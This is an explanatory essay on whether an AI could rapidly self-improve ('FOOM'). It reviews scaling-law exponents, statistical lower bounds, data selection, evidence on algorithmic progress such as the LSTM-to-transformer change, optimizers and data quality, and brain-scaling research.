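The power law for repeated attempts has a different explanation, which is that problems vary in difficulty. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Fifty attempts reduce the chance of failure to about 0.5 percent when p is 10 percent, but only to about 95 percent when p is 0.1 percent. After many attempts, the hardest problems account for nearly all the remaining failures.

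Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when these exponentials average to a power law. Suppose that for small p the density of problems with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1). The average failure rate is then proportional to

∫ (1 − p)^k × p^(b−1) dp

which falls as k^(−b) when k is large. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies a tail of hard problems with this shape. Pythia models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems fitted the account. Failure fell exponentially on each problem and as a power law on average.

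This evidence is about repeated attempts, but similar arithmetic applies to training in linear models. The error on each feature shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the feature's importance. If importance follows a power law across features, the total loss also falls as a power law. Particular skills can therefore improve quickly while the average improves slowly.

### What a better learner could change

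Different learners can have different values of q. If every good learner had the same q, the data explanation would imply that redesigning the network for the same data and objective could yield only constant-factor gains. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) compared a learner whose features stay fixed with one that adjusts them during training. On hard tasks, where β is below 1, the fixed learner's loss fell with training time as t^(−β), and the adaptive learner's fell as t^(−2β/(1+β)). If β is 0.2, adjusting the features raises the exponent from 0.2 to 0.33 on the same data. The advantage disappeared on easy tasks. Experiments with small networks supported the theory.

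Today's networks already adjust their features, so a future AI couldn't make this particular gain again. But the gain does show that the exponent doesn't depend only on the data. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, deriving exponents from both the data's long tail and the way training favours some features over others.

An AI researcher can also choose the data. Suppose the patterns of advanced mathematics start at about rank 1,000,000 in ordinary web text. By filtering the text and generating more mathematics, the AI might move them up to rank 10,000. If the number of features a model learns is proportional to its resources, the model then needs 100 times fewer resources to learn them. This is a constant-factor gain for one subject, but the AI can change the data again whenever it needs another skill. A scaling law fitted to one fixed dataset doesn't limit how much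 the AI can gain this way.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) shows that with a good enough way to rank training examples, error could in theory fall exponentially with the amount of data kept, instead of by a power law. It also reports some better-than-power-law results on images. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that a common approach, scoring each example and keeping those with the best scores, generally fails when it discards 70 percent or more of the data.

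Changing the objective can have a similar effect. A model trained to predict the next word is rewarded for learning almost every pattern in the text, including the long tail of rare ones. A model that only has to label nouns and verbs can ignore most of those rare patterns.

All of this requires examples of the skill. Very little existing text shows how to carry out a long research project or prove a new theorem, so the AI would need examples from people, from stronger models or from its own occasional successes. Generated data can also look varied but come from a simple process, and then the AI would learn as little from it as from the coin tosses. A computer can quickly check whether a proof or a program works, so an AI could quickly collect its own successes in mathematics and programming. For questions about the physical world, it would often have to wait for experiments.

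## What limits does statistics place on any learner?

The second premise of the case against FOOM is that no method has a better exponent than today's methods. Measurements of existing methods can't establish this, so it would take a proof with two parts. The first part, an upper bound, guarantees that a particular method reaches a certain accuracy with given resources. The second, a lower bound, shows that no method in some broad class, including methods nobody has invented, can guarantee better accuracy with the same resources. If the bounds match, the method is optimal within that class.

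*The Minimax Complexity of Distributed Optimization* (2021) recounts how gradient descent once had a gap between its best known guarantee and the lower bound. On a smooth, bowl-shaped problem, its guaranteed error after T steps was about 1/T, and researchers tried both to beat that rate and to prove that nobody could. In 1983 the mathematician Yurii Nesterov found a method that guarantees 1/T², which doubled the exponent. Methods that use only slopes can't raise the exponent further, because this rate matches their lower bound.

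### The price of precision

The simplest statistical limit is on how precisely a learner can estimate an average from a sample. Suppose half of a country supports a new law and a pollster asks n random people whether they support it. The poll's typical error is 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points for 100 people and 0.5 points for 10,000, so making the poll ten times as precise takes 100 times as many people. Random errors partly cancel, so the error in the total count grows only as √n, and dividing by n to get the average leaves an error proportional to 1/√n.

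The Cramér–Rao bound shows when no cleverer use of the same sample could do better. If an estimate is right on average, then

variance ≥ 1 / (n × I)

where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the probabilities of the data change when the unknown quantity changes slightly. For measurements with bell-shaped noise of variance σ², I is 1/σ². The lowest possible variance is therefore σ²/n, and the plain average already achieves it.

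This bound assumes that the probabilities change smoothly with the unknown quantity. That assumption fails when a machine draws numbers evenly between 0 and an unknown maximum. Doubling the average of 1,000 draws estimates the maximum with a typical error of about 1.8 percent. The largest draw is typically only about 0.1 percent too low, and its error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of draws.

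Language models improve too slowly for the 1/√n law to explain. If a model has a fixed number of parameters and some setting of them matches the truth, the error in each parameter falls as 1/√n. The reducible loss depends on the square of that error, so it falls as 1/n, and halving the loss takes twice the data. At the corrected Chinchilla exponent for data, 0.37, halving it takes about 6.5 times the data. Exponents this low can arise when no fixed number of parameters is enough to match the truth.

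### Smoothness and dimension

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, worked out how fast anyone can learn a function of d variables from noisy examples, knowing only that the function is smooth. He measured smoothness by p, the number of times one can differentiate the function. His result is a minimax rate, which is the error of the best possible method on the hardest function in the class. The best achievable error falls as

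n^(−p/(2p+d))

Suppose we estimate the function at one point by averaging the examples within a distance h. The function varies over that neighbourhood, which causes an error of about h^p if we weight the examples suitably. The neighbourhood contains about n × h^d examples, so noise causes an error of about 1/√(n × h^d). Widening the neighbourhood increases the first error and reduces the second. The two errors are equal when h is n^(−1/(2p+d)), which gives Stone's rate.

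The squared error has twice the exponent, 2p/(2p+d). For functions that one can differentiate twice, this gives:

| Number of variables | Exponent of the squared error | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 0.29 | 11 times |
| 100 | 0.038 | 67 million times |

Only the ratio of p to d matters, so a 20-times differentiable function of 100 variables is as easy to learn as the function in the middle row.

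Small exponents can therefore limit even a superintelligence. It could not quickly learn an arbitrary function of 100 variables from random examples if all it knew was that the function was twice differentiable. But as *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) points out, faster rates than Stone's are possible if one assumes more structure. If the function is a sum of 100 separate functions of one variable each, a learner that knows this can achieve the exponent for one variable. Halving the squared error then takes 2.4 times as much data, instead of 67 million times as much.

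Neural networks can exploit some structure in data without being told about it. According to *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026), when data with many variables vary in only a few ways, a network's error can fall at nearly the best rate possible for that smaller number. If the function is a chain of simpler steps, the hardest step determines the rate. These proofs assume that training finds the network that best fits the data, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.

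*Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) proves an optimality result for transformers on an idealised task, in which a model must retrieve the relevant item from a mixture and use it to make a prediction. No method can improve on the transformer's rate on this task, except by a constant multiple in the exponent. That exception matters for the FOOM argument because, in a power law, a constant multiple could raise the exponent from 0.1 to 0.2.

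### Beating a limit by changing the problem

Researchers have beaten the 1/√n law several times by changing its assumptions. A computer can estimate the average of a known function over its inputs by evaluating it at n random inputs, and the error falls as 1/√n. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods spread the inputs evenly instead. For well-behaved functions of d variables, their error is at most about (log n)^d / n, so ten times the precision takes only a little more than ten times the work when there are few variables. With many variables, the (log n)^d factor can cancel this advantage until n is enormous.

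Quantum amplitude estimation has an error of about 1/n after n runs of a quantum program, and that rate is provably optimal too. The method needs a quantum computer and a process that the computer can run forwards and backwards, so it couldn't extract extra information from text that people have already written.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, has tried to learn about networks without running them on sample inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* shows how to estimate the average output of a simple network with random weights. The method starts from the known distribution of inputs and approximates the distribution of values inside the network layer by layer. For a network of width n and a permitted error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's best method takes time proportional to n/ε². At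 a width of 256, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

The method saves more work as the network gets wider, but both formulas contain 1/ε², so ten times the precision still takes 100 times the work. The method also relies on random weights, and ARC has not yet extended it to trained networks. Its advantage is largest for rare events, which sampling can miss entirely. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind this work, discusses using it to train models more efficiently when rare events dominate the loss. In a first trial, training on these estimates worked but did not outperform ordinary training.

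ARC also gives an example in which extra knowledge improves only the constant factor in the error. Suppose we have T samples from a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre, and we want the average of some function over that curve. We can estimate the centre from the samples and then calculate the average exactly for that estimate. This is more accurate than averaging the function over the samples, but the squared error still falls as 1/T.

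In other cases the power law ends. If a sound has no frequency above 20,000 hertz, slightly more than 40,000 measurements a second are enough to reconstruct it exactly, so further measurements add nothing. In a 2021 doctoral thesis, Jonathan Rosenfeld conjectured that "Nyquist learners" could use the same principle to reach the lowest possible error with a finite dataset. Nobody knows whether natural language has a similar limit on its detail.

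### Choosing which questions to ask

A learner that chooses its own data can sometimes replace a power law with exponential improvement. Suppose a machine part breaks under any load above some threshold between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants to find the threshold to within 0.001. A test at 0.5 shows which half contains the threshold, and a test in the middle of that half narrows the range to a quarter. After 10 tests, the range is 1/1,024 wide.

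Now suppose the engineer only gets results for random loads. Only the nearest results on either side of the threshold are useful. With n random tests, the gap between neighbouring loads is typically about 1/n, so finding the threshold to within a thousandth takes about 1,000 tests. Finding it to within a millionth takes about a million random tests, or 20 if the engineer can choose the loads.

Each chosen test provides one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide. Most of the random tests provide almost none, because the engineer can already predict their results. But even an ideal questioner needs at least K yes-or-no answers to obtain K bits. The exponential gain also depends on a rule that connects the answers, so nobody can use bisection to learn 1,000 unrelated telephone numbers. If parts near the threshold break almost at random, each test there reveals little, and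 the power law can return.

Children choose much of what they learn about, which could explain why they need so much less data than language models. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) gives reasons to doubt this explanation, one being that children will watch the same video hundreds of times.

Ben Sorscher and colleagues, in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, studied a learner that can select examples from a pool but can't ask questions. In their theoretical model, the learner has to find a flat boundary between two classes, and the hardest examples are those closest to the boundary. When the learner kept the hardest examples and the share it kept was fixed, its error fell exponentially at first and then followed an ordinary 1/n power law. For the error to continue falling exponentially, the learner had to keep a smaller share of the pool as the pool grew.

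So the exponential improvement is in the number of examples kept, not the number collected. In the engineer's problem, a pool of random tests must have several hundred tests to be likely to contain one within 0.001 of the threshold. Selection can save a lot of training compute, but someone still has to collect and rank the pool.

The ranking also has to be accurate. If a rough first model ranks the examples and its boundary is tilted 10 degrees from the true one, keeping less than about 24 percent of a large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the threshold is 46 percent. The power law returns in both cases. On ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, Sorscher's team could discard about 20 percent of the images without losing accuracy, and most of the earlier ranking methods they tested did poorly.

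Fadhel Ayed and Soufiane Hayou explained one cause of such failures in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*. Keeping only the top-ranked examples changes the mix of data the model learns from, so the model can learn to solve a slightly different problem, and a larger pool doesn't correct this. Choosing a tenth of the training examples at random helped in small tests, but Ayed and Hayou did not claim that this beats the scaling laws.

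*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) derives a case in which selection improves the exponent even when we count every example in the pool, including those discarded. When a linear classifier with N inputs trains on P examples by ordinary least squares, its error falls as √(N/P). If it trains on only the 2N hardest examples, its error falls as N/P. With 40 inputs and 40,000 examples, it would keep 80. This requires knowing exactly which examples are hardest. It also doesn't break a statistical limit, since N/P is the best possible rate for this problem and ordinary least squares uses the data inefficiently. When data are scarce, the easiest examples can be the better ones to keep. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives exact scaling laws for several such strategies.

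Researchers often report the benefit of better data for language models as a compute multiplier. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports one based on more than 500 models, with up to 6.6 billion parameters, trained on 11 datasets selected in different ways. Such multipliers would be evidence of a better exponent only if they kept growing with scale.

### The best learner that nobody can build

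In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a learner that makes almost no assumptions about the data. It considers every computer program that could generate the data, weights each K-bit program by 2^(−K), and averages their predictions using these weights.

Suppose the true source of the data is a program of K bits. Since this program is part of the average, the learner always gives the data at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true program gives them. Taking logarithms,

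learner's total loss ≤ true program's total loss + K bits

This holds for any amount of data. By contrast, if the extra loss per token falls as a power law with an exponent below 1, its total grows without limit. So if a program of finite length could give the true probabilities of human text, the best possible learner's extra loss could not follow such a power law forever.

A power law might still describe the best learner over any range that matters, because K, the length of the program behind human text, could be enormous. In the original Chinchilla formula, the extra loss from finite data is 410.7/D^0.28, which adds up to roughly 460 billion bits, or 57 gigabytes, over Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens. Solomonoff's guarantee is better than this only if the program is shorter than 57 gigabytes. Nobody knows how long it is, but it would have to account for everything that people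 write about.

Nobody can build Solomonoff's learner, because it would have to examine infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can tell which of them will run forever without producing an answer. Its guarantee also doesn't account for compute. ARC's overview mentions AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, plus a random seed, specifies the whole trained network. AlphaZero therefore needed almost no outside information, and nearly all it did need was computation. In a case like this, limits on data matter little compared with how efficient an algorithm can be.

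### How often algorithms reach their limits

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces the history of 113 algorithm families using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family solves one exactly defined problem, such as sorting a list. The paper counts a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowers the worst-case rate at which the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, so constant-factor gains don't count. Lowering that rate is the computing equivalent of a better exponent.

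On average, a family had 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm. About half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14 percent improved so much that previously impossible problems became practical. For example, the algorithms in one family find the arrangement of records that makes lookups fastest. The simplest method takes exponentially many steps, but in 1971 Donald Knuth published one that takes only about n² steps for n records.

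The improvements were large but rare, and they mattered more for larger problems. The share of families that improved faster than computer hardware was 18 percent for problems with a thousand items and 43 percent for problems with a billion.

An algorithm with a better exponent can have a constant so large that the algorithm is useless in practice. This is why nobody uses the fastest known methods for multiplying matrices. But Sherry and Thompson found that such cases were unusual, and that the constants had barely changed in most of the algorithm families they could check.

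*How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) reports that later researchers looked for lower bounds for the same families and found that 64 percent of the algorithms they surveyed were already optimal. This gives some support to the second premise, since proved limits are common and the best known methods often reach them. However, lower bounds are easier to prove for textbook problems because these have exact definitions, which "learn from human text" lacks.

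A proved limit may also matter less than it seems. No comparison sort can beat n × log n steps, but a teacher with a million exam papers marked from 0 to 100 doesn't have to compare them in pairs. Counting how many papers received each mark sorts the marks in about n steps. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only sorting by comparison.

### Is language-model training near a limit?

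Nobody has shown that the power law seen in language models is a limit on every learner. Someone would have to define a class of texts, prove a lower bound for every learner on that class, and show that present training methods reach it. They would also need evidence that real text is about as hard as the hardest texts in the class.

Cagnetta and colleagues have come closest with their theory, which predicts the data exponent from the statistics of a text. They suggest that these statistics may set a fundamental limit for language models, and that a broad class of deep networks may share the same exponent and differ only in constant factors. This is very nearly the second premise, but their noise threshold, about 1/√P for P training tokens, applies to each correlation separately. If 10,000 pairs of words follow one rule equally often, a learner that pools them can detect a correlation 100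 times weaker. The convolutional network that beat transformers on an artificial language had a similar advantage, because it treated a pattern the same way wherever it appeared.

Liu argues that language-model training is limited by the softmax function, which slows learning, rather than by the amount of data. If so, the measured exponents don't reflect a limit on data. Transformers also fell short of the best possible exponent on the random walks that Barkeshli and colleagues studied. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found only very small differences in exponent between older and newer training methods, but that comparison can't show what an untried method would do.

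The second premise is therefore still a conjecture. Known theorems rule out neither 0.37 nor 1 as the best possible data exponent for human text.

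## Have better algorithms changed the exponent?

We can also test the second premise, that no method has a better exponent, against the history of machine learning. If some past improvement made the scaling curve steeper, the methods before it weren't asymptotically optimal, which makes it more plausible that today's aren't either. If every improvement only moved the curve down, the premise is more plausible.

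### Measuring progress in saved compute

Algorithmic progress is a fall in the compute needed to reach the same performance. The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which newer models get credit for their date. A model from year Y performs as if it had

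N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

parameters, where N is the real number, Y₀ is a reference year and g is the rate of improvement. A similar term with its own rate applies to the training data. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two rates add up to the growth of effective compute. On this fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the years 2014 to 2023 that multiplies to about 22,000, though no comparison within the data showed a saving that large.

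The formula treats a better algorithm as extra compute and holds the exponents fixed, so we can't use the 22,000 figure to determine whether the exponents changed. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents drift over the years, and these fitted almost as well. The same records therefore fit either a long series of small savings in compute or a few changes that made the curve steeper while laboratories were rapidly adding compute.

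Newer estimates of the yearly saving vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning, is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the cheapest model to reach each level of capability and found that the saving might be 60 times a year. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pooled four estimates, relying mainly on the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it, and got about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

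Small samples explain some of the disagreement. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a rate of 5^12, or about 240 million times a year. The 2024 study's rate may also be too high, for a different reason. The study calculates the rate by dividing by the data exponent, which its fit put at only about 0.04. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give much larger values. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) concludes that the rate may be about nine times too high, which would stretch the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years.

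### What a steeper curve looks like

Suppose an old method has a reducible loss of A₁ × C^(−α₁) and a new one has A₂ × C^(−α₂). We can ask how much compute the new method needs to match the old one, and divide the old method's compute C by the answer:

saving = constant × C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the saving is a constant factor. If they are 0.1 and 0.2, the saving grows as the square root of C, so 100 times the compute makes the saving 10 times larger.

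A saving that grows with scale is therefore evidence of a better exponent, but not proof. The curves might bend outside the measured range, or the researchers might have tuned one method better at some sizes than at others.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for this sign in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a modern system and measuring how much more compute it then needed. They tested activation functions (the simple operation each artificial neuron applies), ways of encoding each word's position, normalization (keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range), learning-rate schedules and optimizers. Most of these individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

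The savings also overlapped. Before transformers, leading language models were often long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. A transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. At small scale, the modern transformer with all the improvements needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, but multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7.

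The team had accounted for less than a factor of ten out of the 22,000 it needed to explain, so it trained three families of networks, with sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The families were LSTMs, modern transformers, and transformers with four components returned to roughly their 2017 form. The team subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to each family. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

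| Network | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

The two transformer curves are nearly parallel, so the later refinements mostly moved the curve down. The step from LSTM to transformer made the curve steeper. With these exponents, the compute saving over the LSTM grows as C^0.28, so it almost doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the saving rose from a factor of 7.9 at a high loss to a factor of 29 at a lower one. Extrapolating to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations gives a factor of 352.

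The researchers then estimated the total gain through 2023. They multiplied the factor of 352 by 3.7 for the Chinchilla way of dividing compute and by 2.6 for everything else, which gave about 3,360. Measured logarithmically, 88 percent of that total comes from the two changes whose benefit grows with scale. With only 10^16 training operations, the total gain could be as low as 20.

This is the clearest evidence against the second premise. LSTMs and transformers are both neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and here they learned from the same text, so neither the text nor gradient descent alone determines the exponent. Anyone who measured the LSTM curve in 2016 and concluded that its slope was a law of nature would have been wrong within a year. The transformer's exponent could still be the best possible, but showing that would now require an argument specific to transformers.

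The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and changing the gap between the exponents by 25 percent can put the 2023 total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Few people have tuned LSTMs at large sizes, so more effort might narrow the gap. But the runs used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers probably gain more from longer ones, which could widen the gap. An earlier study of speech by Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, so the difference is less likely to be an accident of this one setup.

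The result also changes the meaning of "algorithmic progress". A series of transformers that differ only in training compute appears to become about 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. But the algorithm hasn't improved at all since the first transformer in the series. An AI working with a fixed stock of chips could not count on that kind of progress continuing. It might also miss the next invention like the transformer, since a method with a better exponent can look mediocre, or even worse than its rivals, in a test that uses little compute.

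### Dividing compute between model and data

Under the original Chinchilla formula, switching from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's roughly doubles the exponent once compute is large enough. Kaplan's recipe increases training data D only as C^0.27, where C is compute. The extra loss from limited data falls as D^(−0.28), which makes it fall as C^(−0.076), and with enough compute this slow term dominates. Dividing compute optimally between model size and data gives an exponent of about 0.155.

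So the curve did become steeper in the long run, although the two recipes perform about equally well over the range Kaplan's team studied. The transformer could have followed the steeper curve all along, but the old recipe trained it on too little data. The improvement therefore came from correcting a mistake, which a laboratory can do only once, and not from finding a better learner. It is also unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's recipe closely, so the historical saving of 3.7 is partly hypothetical.

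### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It can therefore have far more parameters than an ordinary transformer without doing more arithmetic per token. Gundlach's team took a constant twofold saving from earlier literature, which would lower the curve without changing its exponent.

Later measurements suggest that the scaling curve also became steeper. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares two of them in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates a 20-fold saving in compute at 10^20 operations, and *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a 7-fold saving at 10^22. Both find that the saving grows with compute, but their figures conflict because the larger saving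 is at the smaller budget, so the new exponent is unknown. If the trend is real, the 2017 transformer was not asymptotically optimal either.

### Optimizers such as Muon

An optimizer is the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its parameters. The standard one, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's change separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, updates a whole matrix of parameters at once and evens out the size of the change across directions, so that the network also learns from weak but consistent signals.

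Muon's developers and several other teams reported large savings over AdamW, but *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many such comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing one setting in a popular recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. When every optimizer was carefully tuned, Muon and similar methods were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, Muon's curve would be slightly flatter than AdamW's.

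Other teams found a steadier advantage. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) cites one team that kept a saving of about 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion parameters by adjusting the settings with scale, and another that found Muon matched AdamW with 52 percent of the compute. The most direct test of the slope is in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), which fitted a separate power law, with no floor, to each optimizer. Muon needed 1.55 times less compute than AdamW, and a variant called MuonMD needed 2.01 times less. All three had nearly the same exponent, about 0.05, so Muon lowered the curve without making it much steeper.

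Some evidence suggests that optimizers can do more than this. Ramani and Jain compared simplified optimizers on an artificial problem in which a network combines fixed random features. As the network grew, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.12 under plain gradient descent, 0.16 under a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 under a stand-in for Muon. However, they stopped training after 2,000 steps. On this problem, plain gradient descent would eventually reach essentially the same solution as the other two, so part of the difference in exponents reflects unfinished training. Ramani and Jain leave open whether the effect carries over to large language models.

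*Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) likewise reports a small test with transformers in which AdamW had a better exponent than a plain form of gradient descent, 0.021 against 0.005. Gundlach's team found hardly any difference between the same two methods after following newer advice on setting up the plain one. Tuning that gets worse with scale can look just like a worse exponent.

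### Better data

Most estimates of algorithmic progress also include the compute that laboratories save by training on better text. Ho and colleagues warned that their method can't separate better data from better use of data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the improvement came from the data. Laboratories had moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often machine-written text, while the networks changed little between 2022 and 2024 apart from their size.

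In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, since losses on different texts aren't comparable. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and switching recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut it by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 per year, so here too the savings overlapped.

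The large share for data may not hold at the frontier. Carefully chosen text helps a small model because its capacity is limited, but a very large model can learn from almost anything useful, and strict filtering may leave it with too little training data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, found that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. The choice of test also matters, because text that resembles exam questions will seem more useful than it is if the test consists of exam questions.

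Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), reached a lower figure. People who retrain GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on modern educational text need roughly 3 to 10 times fewer tokens to match the original on a common test. But OpenAI probably trained on a small dataset many times over, while the newer models were trained on a larger one once. Gundlach suspects that if the amount of text were equal, better quality would reduce the tokens needed by a factor of only 2 to 4.

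Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, inflates the figures further because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation, and that fall is the main component of Tadepalli's estimate. Distillation probably also helps explain why MIRI's figure for catching up is so high. It reduces the compute needed for an existing ability, but FOOM needs abilities that no teacher has yet.

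### Learning more from the same text

Compute for training grows much faster than the supply of text, so laboratories increasingly want to know how much a model can learn from a fixed amount. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies training with limited data and unlimited compute. Its recipe trains networks on the same text many times, with strong regularization to discourage memorising. The loss then falls as a power law in network size towards a floor, which is the lowest loss the recipe can reach with that text.

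Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions gives a lower floor on the loss. With 200 million tokens, the best combination of methods did as well as the baseline would have with 5.17 times as much text. A single model an eighth of the size kept 83 percent of the gain from averaging, so most of the benefit doesn't require running all those networks afterwards.

At the corrected Chinchilla exponent for data, a 5.17-fold saving in text would remove almost half of the extra loss that comes from limited text. The fitted laws predict that the saving stays about the same with more text, so it would be a constant-factor gain that leaves the slope unchanged. Applying that prediction to Chinchilla is a long extrapolation, since Chinchilla trained on 7,000 times as many tokens. Even with a fivefold saving, models would need far more words than a child hears.

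### How much constant-factor room is left?

The third premise of the case against FOOM is that the remaining constant-factor gains are too small or too slow. To judge their size, we would need to know how far current methods are from the most efficient ones with the same exponent. Hardly anyone has tried to estimate that gap.

The best evidence comes from a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Competitors train a network about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on fixed data, as fast as they can on eight chips. Gundlach found that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 30 in total, and that the gains were similar for a network 12 times larger. So a long run of constant-factor gains is possible, and progress had recently sped up. But some of the tricks suit only this contest, and Gundlach's team had measured a much smaller improvement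 for 2019 to 2023 than the contest implies.

Gundlach thinks it "entirely possible" that the need for compute and data could fall by several more orders of magnitude before levelling off, especially if researchers make larger changes to the architecture. At the Chinchilla exponents, a further 1,000-fold reduction would cut the reducible loss by about 70 percent. But Gundlach offers no calculation for this possibility, which he mentions at the end of a blog post, and larger changes to the architecture are also the most likely to change the exponent.

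Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses that there is about a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year once AI automates AI research. This implies at least a 15 percent chance that such a gain is possible. He thinks such a gain is unlikely, partly because people would probably have found easy gains of that size already. But the failure to find them so far is weak evidence about what a much larger or more capable research effort could find.

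Neither guess is based on a physical or mathematical limit. *Why AI may not foom* imagines a program that is already 25 percent efficient. Nobody knows the percentage for language models, because nobody has worked out the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss.

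## What do brains show about better ways to learn?

Both sides of the FOOM debate use brains as evidence, because nobody designed them and they almost certainly don't learn by gradient descent as neural networks do. Brains seem to gain ability slowly as they get bigger, which suggests a scaling curve like the one for neural networks and is evidence against FOOM. But a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model trains on, which suggests that a far better way to learn exists.

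### A scaled-up primate brain

If human intelligence depended on a special design, the human brain might not follow the same rules as other primate brains. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, looked for such a difference by dissolving brains into a uniform liquid and counting the cells in samples. She found about 86 billion neurons, roughly what one would expect of any primate brain that size. In *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012), she reached the same conclusion about the brain's energy use. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) adds that the share of neurons in our cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, isn't the highest among primates. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, puts the total number of neurons in the human brain anywhere from 61 to 99 billion.

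More neurons don't always mean more ability. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant had 257 billion neurons, but 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to control movement. The rest of its brain had only about 6 billion, while the human cortex alone has about 16 billion. The number of cortical neurons looks like a better guide to ability, though the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, may have twice as many as we do.

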